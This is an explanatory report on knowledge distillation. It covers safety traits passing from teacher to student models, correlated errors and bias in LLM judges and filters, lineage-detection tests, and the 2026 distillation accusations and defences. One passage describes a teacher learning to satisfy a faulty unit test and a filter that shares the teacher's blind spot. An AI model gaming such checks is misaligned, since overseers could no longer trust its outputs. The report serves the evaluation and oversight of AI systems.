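| Qwen2.5, SORRY-Bench compliance (lower is safer) | 34.1% | 42.1% (harm-accepting) | 48.9% (original) |

Granite seems slightly safer after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than it was before training, but it is 16.6 points less safe than the original teacher's student. None of the three students of the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher became significantly less harm-avoidant than before training. For Qwen2.5's refusals, both teachers' students became less safe than the original model, but comparing them only with each other misleadingly makes the harm-accepting teacher look like an improvement.

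As in tests for hidden traits, the control teacher should be an earlier version of the same model or one that had similar training with neutral content. It should also answer the same questions equally well. In a pilot by Tang and Yen, harm acceptance rose 68% as much in a teacher trained on neutral statements as in one trained on undesirable traits, so the format of the training had caused most of the change.

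Running the same tests on two other models helps to identify the cause. A student fine-tuned on human-written answers shows how much damage would have happened without a teacher. The teacher's own results show whether it had any safeguards to pass on.

The tests should cover:

- harmful requests, in every language the product supports and with the chat markers users will get
- harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch a model that refuses everything
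- decisions that set a goal against people's safety, with matching cases where only property is at risk
- the use of tools, since Tang and Yen's harm-accepting students chose openly harmful tools more often than their harm-avoiding ones

Measuring the student's accuracy can't replace these tests. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation disproportionately passes on a teacher's errors, and that random controls often improve accuracy as much as distillation does.

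If other people will fine-tune the model, the developer should repeat the safety tests after a short round of harmless training. Shang and colleagues' students looked almost equally safe before such training, and the differences appeared only afterwards. Each comparison also needs several training runs, because changing only the random seed changed harm-avoidance scores by up to 9 points in Tang and Yen's students.

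## Using related models to check one another

Developers often use one language model to check another, for instance to filter a teacher's answers before training or to grade the student's answers afterwards. The check is weaker if the two models are related, because they may have picked up the same mistakes from the same starting weights, web pages or teacher.

Retraining a checker on the same data can fix only some of its failures. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, give two reasons why models trained on one dataset fail together. Some failures come from chance in the training run, and a new run can avoid them. Others come from gaps in the data, such as a rare case with no examples, and retraining on the same data won't fix them. For a case that makes up one example in 1,000, it takes about 4,600 random examples to cut the chance of such a gap to 1%.

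### Joint misses

If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all errors, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4% get past both. In that case, the second checker catches only 36% of the errors the first one misses, even though it catches 90% of all errors.

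### The effective number of judges

For a larger panel, the developer can ask how many independent judges would be equally informative. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair of judges has correlation r. The variance of the average of N judges' errors is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\,r\right]$$

With independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number, so the effective number of judges is

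$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of r = 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, or about 1.47.

The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, June 2026). In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible answers, and the price serves as the group's forecast. In the study, language models traded on questions with one true and one false answer. A market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, but markets of up to 40 copies did no better.

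Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 models with uncorrelated errors.

Begin and colleagues conclude that preference tuning causes much of the correlation. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after DPO. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In another 8-billion-parameter model it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but that model was barely better than guessing before DPO, which may exaggerate the change.

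This is good evidence that DPO makes copies of one model fail together. Each comparison was between copies of the same model, so it doesn't show that DPO has this effect across different developers' models.

A high effective number is also not a goal in itself. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 cut the correlation between copies from 0.65 to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 69.5% to 61.9%, because random mistakes lower accuracy even when they are independent.

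Panels of well-known models from different companies don't do much better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, versus 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn from the human answers, were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges.

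Ambiguous answer labels, which the models might have read differently from the people, can't be the whole explanation. The panel still counted as only 2.0 independent judges on 1,000 pairs of answers with a definite winner.

### Predicting which models fail together

Developer names are a poor guide to which models make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Keeping only one judge per developer lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9.

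In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied what predicts shared errors among 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, though tempting wrong options may partly explain this. On the larger leaderboard, this agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when models shared a developer and 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developer and architecture.

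Some pairs of models with unrelated names were very similar. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

A developer may be able to spot such pairs from ordinary answers, without a marked test. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated shared structure by measuring how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after allowing for their length and mix of characters. Among 38 models, pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answers less often, but the correlation was only −0.22 after controls for ability and similarity of meaning. Five-model panels chosen for less shared structure gave 11.4 wrong answers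 per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. Once the researchers had accounted for this structure, differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors.

Graded tests show more directly whether models make the same mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often pairs among 18 models failed together than each question's difficulty predicted. It gave more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. Models acting as judges were more likely to accept another model's wrong answers if they shared more failures with it, with a correlation of 0.51. Giving such judges less weight raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a majority vote.

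*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that using a model from a different family to check solutions was often more useful than using one from the same family, and especially more useful than self-checking. Stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those from other families. A model from a different family is therefore a sensible first choice of checker, but the developer still has to test the particular pair.

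### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether models acting as judges give higher marks to models like themselves. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

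Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple choice and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

A judge can overrate a model that shares its errors even if it has no preference for familiar writing. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks an answer right when it matches its own. Two models each get 60 questions right, all of them among those 80. One model repeats 15 of the judge's 20 errors and the other repeats 5. The judge scores them at 75% and 65%, although both are 60% accurate.

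Kim and colleagues showed the same mechanism by using one model as the judge and grading other models against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as errors whenever the judge's answer was wrong. So a developer can't rely on such a judge to show that a student has surpassed it.

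### Preference leakage

Distillation can make models alike in this way. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against one another.

Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for GPT-4o and the corresponding excess for Gemini with its own student.

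With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a second student model. So the bias doesn't appear with every pair of judges, though the score doesn't measure a preference that both judges share.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers then varied how the judge was related to the teacher:

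| Judge's relation to the student's teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The bias was almost as strong after an extra generation of distillation. The low score in the last row is harder to interpret, because the older judges were also weaker, and a judge that chose at random would score zero.

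The training signal also mattered. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only ranked pairs of answers for DPO. Under hard-label distillation, the score rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no safe threshold.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so a good part of the bias comes from how the answers are presented.

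### Bias or real quality

Critics argue that much apparent bias has other causes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, and compares the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add that a judge that got a question wrong may also be unsure which answer is right, and so choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge chose that one as often.

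On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B had seemed to favour its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it favoured other models' wrong answers even more often. On open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 43.5% to a surplus of 22.9 points. About half of the earlier results the researchers re-examined lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no significant self-preference among ten judges after accounting for the quality of what they judged.

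These results concern judges rating their own work. The objection that the preferred answers may simply be better is weaker against the preference-leakage experiment, because different judges compare the same answers. If the student model trained on GPT-4o's outputs were simply better, Gemini should prefer it too.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of comparison to test for family bias without distillation. Models from four open families judged answers from their own and other families, but never their own answers. Comparing how different judges treated the same family showed that all four favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for human ratings didn't reduce this bias. Much of it was associated with how familiar the text was to the judge, and judges found their own family's text about twice as predictable per token. Comparing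 how each judge treated different families instead made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, but that comparison mostly measured which family wrote better answers.

The order of the answers was a bigger problem for these judges than model family. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge changed its choice when the researchers swapped the two answers, so a developer should always run each comparison in both orders.

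Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already compared, because even a fixed set of answers can't show which judge is right. GPT-4 wrongly preferred related students, such as Vicuna, 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help, even though removing style had worked in the controlled experiment. The leakage is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the judge and the test.

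### Filters that share the teacher's blind spot

When a judge filters training data, its errors become part of what the student learns. Suppose a teacher writes 80 correct answers, 10 with assorted errors and 10 with the same misconception. A judge that shares the misconception removes only the assorted errors. The data is now 89% correct instead of 80%, but all the remaining errors come from the misconception, which has grown from 10% of the answers to 11%.

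A November 2026 experiment shows this clearly, though with image generators rather than language models. The teacher in *What to Practice and What to Trust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had learned through RL with a reward that checked objects' positions by drawing boxes around them. For "a cup on top of a table", the reward required only that the cup's box be higher than the table's, so the teacher often drew the cup floating in mid-air. A filter using a similar rule then accepted these images.

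Of 119 "on top of" images that passed this filter, 40 showed floating objects. The researchers also tried using a vision-language model to check whether the objects touched. Student models trained on the images it selected drew touching objects 89.9% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the original filter. When the researchers replaced more of the good images with floating ones, the figure fell to 76.1%, even though floating images made up only 9.8% of the training data. Scores on the main test of position and counting barely changed.

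The control experiments link the damage to the shared flaw. The better filter did not help when the images came from a model without the teacher's RL training, and the box filter did no harm with another teacher that rarely drew floating objects. Overall, filtering added 5.7 points on position and counting.

The same risk exists whenever a developer trains a teacher with RL and then filters its answers with the same reward. For example, a teacher that has learned to satisfy a faulty unit test will produce code that passes that test again.

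### Choosing a checker

The developer should start with a few hundred of the main model's actual errors on questions with known answers, and a similar number of its correct answers. Each candidate checker marks all of them. The joint-miss rate is the share of errors that every checker in a proposed combination accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that at least one of them rejects.

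Kohli found that the effective number of judges stabilized after about 200 questions, but measuring rare joint misses, the errors that both checkers miss, takes more. If two checkers have no joint misses on 200 errors, their true joint-miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The questions should also come from the work the model will do, and the developer should read the joint misses, since several of the same kind suggest a common blind spot.

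The judge that supervises training should be different from the one that evaluates the result, as *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) recommends. The paper acknowledges that the judges are separate only within the experiment, because they may still share pretraining data.

Some checks shouldn't depend on language models. A system can run code, recalculate sums and verify formal proofs with a proof checker, though mechanical rules can miss errors too, as the floating cups show. People should also inspect a random sample of the answers that every model accepted. Many systems call in a person only when the models disagree, so nobody reviews the errors that all the models missed.

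### A weaker but less related checker

An unrelated checker may be worth using even if it misses more errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The developer accepts an answer only if two checkers both pass it. The existing checker misses 10% of errors and rejects 5% of correct answers. There are two candidates for the other place:

| | Related checker | Unrelated checker |
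|---|---|---|
| Errors it misses on its own | 10% | 20% |
| Correct answers it rejects on its own | 5% | 15% |
| Correlation with the existing checker | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Errors that both checkers miss | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Correct answers that either checker rejects | 62 | 166 |

The unrelated checker lets through half as many errors as the related one, even though it misses twice as many on its own. If the correlation stayed this low, the unrelated checker could miss almost half of all errors before the related one did better on this measure.

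The unrelated checker stops 3.2 more errors but rejects 104 more correct answers, or about 33 for each additional error stopped. That may be too many if a person has to review every rejected answer. The unrelated checker is probably the better choice for filtering training data, because the teacher can usually write replacements easily, provided that the checker doesn't keep rejecting the same unusual but correct methods.

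## Tracing which models a model was trained on

Anyone choosing an unrelated checker or a control teacher has to know which models each candidate learned from. A developer with good lineage records can look this up. Everyone else has to rely on technical tests, each of which detects only some kinds of inheritance, or on what the suspected teacher's owner chooses to publish.

### What a lineage record should hold

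A useful record covers every model that wrote, rewrote, selected or scored training data, as well as the model the developer started from:

| Entry | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The exact checkpoint, with its own lineage record | Hidden traits pass most strongly between copies of one model |
| Teachers | Name, version and dates of use | Two versions of a model can be very different teachers |
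| Teacher settings | System prompt, temperature, answers kept per prompt | A system prompt can plant a trait, and a low temperature narrows the answers |
| Prompts | Their source, and any model that wrote them | They decide which of the teacher's abilities the student sees |
| Rewriting models | Name, version and instructions | A rewriting model acts as another teacher |
| Filters and judges | Every rule, judge and reward model, and the share of data each rejected | Errors that the judge shares with the teacher survive |
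| Web text | Collection dates, and the estimated share that models wrote | Training on it can be accidental distillation |

Before filtering the answers, the developer should also save a random sample from each teacher. Without it, nobody can later check what the filter removed.

Models used to judge training data are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to write tasks and to score and filter training data, as well as to supply answers. If so, a list of the models whose text Zhipu's student models imitated would leave out much of Claude's influence.

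The share of web text written by models is the hardest entry to fill in, and the developer can only estimate it. One way is to run a detector over a sample of pages and correct for its mistakes:

$$\text{model-written share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Suppose the detector flags 12% of pages, catches 80% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The estimated share of model-written pages is then (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. If the false-alarm rate is really 8%, the estimate drops to under 6%. The developer should therefore measure that rate on pages from before chatbots were common and record a range of estimates. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that such detectors are often unreliable, and that most are designed only to detect whether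 any model wrote a text, not which one.

### How a hidden teacher links models

A model's name can leave out most of the models that influenced it. A model distilled from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the maths teacher in several of the on-policy experiments, is influenced by work from Skywork, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It is also influenced by OpenAI's models, because their answers were in the web text used in training R1.

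Models used in research often share an ancestor too. The models in the "cross-family" experiment, for example, were all built on Qwen. Researchers assembled 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 to test for common ancestry, and 69 of the 210 pairs were related.

A shared teacher is harder to find than shared weights. Suppose ten companies each release a model, and five of the companies privately trained theirs on answers from the same teacher. Ten of the 45 pairs of models are then related, although no two models share a developer or starting weights.

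Developers may not know which model generated their training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot answered some of its customers' requests with text from Claude while presenting it as the work of its own Kimi models. Anyone who trained on those answers would have trained on Claude's outputs but recorded the source as Kimi. According to the same report, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Buyers of such data have to rely on the vendor to tell them which model wrote it.

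### Tests for models without a record

The available tests need different kinds of access and detect different things:

| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Weight independence | Both models' weights | One model descends from the other, or both from a third |
| Membership | The suspect's token probabilities, and private records of the text | Training on those particular texts |
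| Watermark | A secret key and plenty of the suspect's text | Training on marked text |
| Planted fingerprint | The suspect's answers to chosen questions | Training on the owner's answers about that subject |
| Style classifier | Text from the suspect and from possible teachers | Similar writing, whatever the cause |

A model's statement about who made it is weaker evidence than any of these, since the model may have learned the name from web pages.

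### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. If someone reorders the units and their connections together, the model behaves exactly as before. There is no reason to expect two models trained from separate random starts to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in the same positions.

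Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turn this into a test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measure how well the pairing preserves the original order. With only ten units, a pairing between unrelated models would preserve the order perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. The test uses a rank correlation, so it also counts partial matches.

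The test gives exact p-values, so flagging pairs with a p-value below 0.01 will wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, whatever data the models were trained on. Among 10,000 unrelated pairs, that would mean about 100 false alarms. A much stricter threshold would still have caught all 69 related pairs in the 21-model sample, because their p-values were extremely small. One of those models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens starting from Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2.

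Exact p-values require models that share an architecture and whose units nobody has reordered. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues align the units first and then measure similarity. This version doesn't guarantee an error rate, but its scores on 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as real p-values would be, and its scores on related pairs were almost zero. It can also compare individual layers, and Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta initialized the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

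None of this detects whether a model was trained on another model's text. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a model distilled from another's outputs as independent, because its training began from its own randomly initialized weights. Their test would link Alpaca to LLaMA, whose weights it started from, but not to the OpenAI model that generated its training data.

### Looking for remembered text

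Models tend to give slightly higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar text they weren't, and membership tests measure this difference. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes an older method that compares a suspect model's performance on the training data of the owner's model with its performance on similar data the owner held back. The paper's own method uses the order of the training data. Models remember examples from later in training better, so if the owner shuffled the data and the suspect model's probabilities correlate with the shuffled order, the suspect model probably descends from the owner's.

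A teacher's owner could apply the same logic to the teacher's answers. For each of 1,000 prompts from one customer, the teacher writes two answers. The owner sends one, chosen at random, and keeps the other. A model that never trained on the sent answers should score the sent answer higher than the kept one about 500 times. If a suspect model does so 540 times, the chance that a model that never trained on them would do so at least that often is about 0.6%. Merely writing like the teacher wouldn't produce this result, because both answers come from the teacher.

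For the test, the owner needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A student model that saw each answer only once may also have memorized too little for the test to detect. A positive result doesn't identify who collected the answers, since the customer may have posted them online, where a different developer found them.

### Watermarks that survive in students

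A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green", and the model slightly favours those. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a student trained on the text picks up the same preference.

The test counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens. Finding 55 green tokens in 100 from a student is weak evidence, because chance would produce at least that many about 18% of the time. The probability of getting at least 550 in 1,000 by chance is less than one in a thousand. Repeated phrases can distort this calculation, because a sentence that the student writes twenty times is only one piece of evidence. *TextSeal* (2026) therefore removes duplicates at two levels before testing.

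*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models by having a watermarked teacher continue 40,000 snippets of web text and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the results. The watermark passed to the student even though Llama is not a mixture-of-experts model. Control students, trained on text from an unwatermarked version of the teacher, triggered false alarms slightly more often than the intended 1%. The watermark's owner should therefore set the detection threshold using control students like these as well as ordinary unrelated text.

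Watermarking a model's outputs doesn't stop another model from learning from them. In *TextSeal*'s experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a larger model's solutions to 5,000 maths problems gained 10% to 15% on GSM8K whether or not the solutions were watermarked.

### Planted fingerprints

A fingerprint is more specific than a watermark, because the owner teaches the model an unusual pattern that appears in answers on a chosen subject. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested one called PROSE, planted in answers to school maths problems. Each student trained on the teacher's answers to 1,000 prompts, a mixture of maths problems and general instructions. The researchers then asked 100 maths questions and counted the answers that contained the fingerprint:

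| Maths problems among the 1,000 prompts | Maths answers with the fingerprint | General answers with the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 50 | 57 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 100 | 78 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 800 | 93 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The method counts 22 or more answers as proof of copying, so 50 marked examples were enough. The student in the first row scored zero even though it had trained entirely on the teacher's text. That text was on a subject without fingerprints, so the test would have missed the copying. An owner who wants to detect copying in general has to plant fingerprints in several subjects.

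*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents this kind of tool as a way for model owners to enforce their licence terms while offering access. The main weakness for that use is that a fingerprint shows where the text came from but not how the student's developer got it. An innocent developer's model could pick up the same fingerprint from marked answers on public web pages, though it would probably be weaker because those answers would be a tiny part of the training data.

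### Style and decisions

Style classifiers need the least access. They can work well when the list of possible teachers is short, as in the preference-leakage experiment. But a classifier trained on three teachers will output one of those three even if the real teacher was a fourth. Similar training data can also produce similar writing without any distillation.

*Stemma* (2026) maps a model's outputs to a fixed set of choices and compares which inputs lead to which choice. This is meant to avoid relying on style, since open-ended answers can express one meaning in many ways, and their wording can shift with the prompt or after further training. The method separated related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods. But even unrelated models make similar choices when they find the same questions hard or learned from the same web pages, so a test like this needs unrelated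 models of similar ability as controls.

Even a good test can mislead when few of the models tested are students. Suppose 10 of 200 models were trained on a certain teacher's outputs, and a test correctly flags 90% of students and wrongly flags 5% of the other models. It would flag 9 students and 9 or 10 non-students. Requiring a positive result from a second, equally accurate test would leave about 8 students and, on average, 0.5 non-students, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two tests that both react to chatbot text picked up from the web would flag many of the same non-students.

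### The accusations of 2026

The best-known claims that one model was trained on another's outputs come mainly from providers' records of who used their models, not from tests of this kind. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had harvested outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, citing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

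Anthropic's September report named seven companies. These are its minimum counts, with daily averages worked out from them:

| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
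| Zhipu | | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none given | | |
| SenseTime | | none given | | |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's June and September figures also overlap, so they can't be added.

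On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The list in Anthropic's report includes all of these companies except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime.

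The advisory is unusually specific, but some of its details conflict. It states that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, so a lineage claim needs version numbers and dates. Their list of Moonshot's teachers also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for free.

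The two accounts also differ on Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable's output. Anthropic describes only one such attempt, by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic may have withheld some of its evidence, and outsiders can't check either claim.

### What the counts don't measure

The number of exchanges attributed to a company can differ from the number of examples it trained on. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in one ten-day period and believes Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. DeepSeek's February total included requests for Claude to grade answers. Some of the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and DeepSeek also answered their own customers' questions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share ended up in training data.

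The counts also don't show how much a model gained, since the experiments with mixed teachers found that more data doesn't always help a student. A company can query a model heavily and still owe most of its progress to its own pretraining and RL, so the agencies are wrong to infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development and not a supplement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

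Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so it is plausible that the American models' answers contributed a lot to the companies' models. To measure that contribution, someone would have to train the same base model twice, once with those answers and once with the same amount of data from other sources, and compare the results. Only the accused companies have the data to do this for their own models.

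### Replies and the dispute over permission

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the ministry called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) noted that the ministry hadn't addressed any of the claims about individual companies. As far as was publicly known, the companies hadn't either. The accusers' account is therefore the only detailed one, though the companies' silence isn't an admission.

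Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object that these companies did it covertly and without permission. Large American providers generally forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build competing models. Such terms date back to at least 2023, when Stanford's researchers cited OpenAI's as one reason for limiting Alpaca to non-commercial use.

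Critics doubt that training on another model's outputs is unusual. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's February post, argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation, since developers collect a stronger model's answers and train on them. Fortune (2026) also questioned where "industry standard practice begins". Providers can also be accused of inconsistency, because they trained their own models on a great deal of writing without the authors' permission.

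The strongest reply to that charge is that opening accounts under false identities is deceptive, whatever one thinks of training on public text. The argument from terms of service is weaker, because a contract binds the customer who accepted it, and a developer who finds a chatbot's answers on a public web page may never have agreed to those terms.

### Making answers less useful for distillation

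Providers can also change what a distiller gets, mainly by withholding the model's full reasoning and showing a summary instead. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, describes a test of this method. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, or 8.6 points lower. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell whether that difference is most of what it gained from the full reasoning or only a small part.

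Anthropic also uses classifiers that block suspicious requests, and it limits accounts that keep making them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's newer methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. If that reduction applied to all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain, which is still more than the roughly 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train R1's students.

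These protections also affect ordinary users. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, including those it blocks by mistake, and some developers have had to update their software to work with the new protections. Customers who see only a summary also find it harder to check how the model reached its answer.

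The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could harm a wrongly suspected customer more than a refusal would, because the customer can complain about a blocked request but may never notice that an answer has been made worse.

### Proposed laws

The main US proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection by late July 2026, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan on concerns about the bill. The White House had already classed foreign distillation as a national security threat and judged existing computer fraud and trade secret laws inadequate.

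Critics are mainly concerned that the bill's definition of the offence relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. A provider could in effect alter the scope of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. Under the alternative that 何 describes, the offence would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. The bill would also create a public list of offenders, and critics want each entry to include a public summary of the evidence, so that the list doesn't depend on AI companies' unverified claims about their competitors. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

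In October, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance could help if it included common standards for evidence, such as control students and published false-alarm rates.

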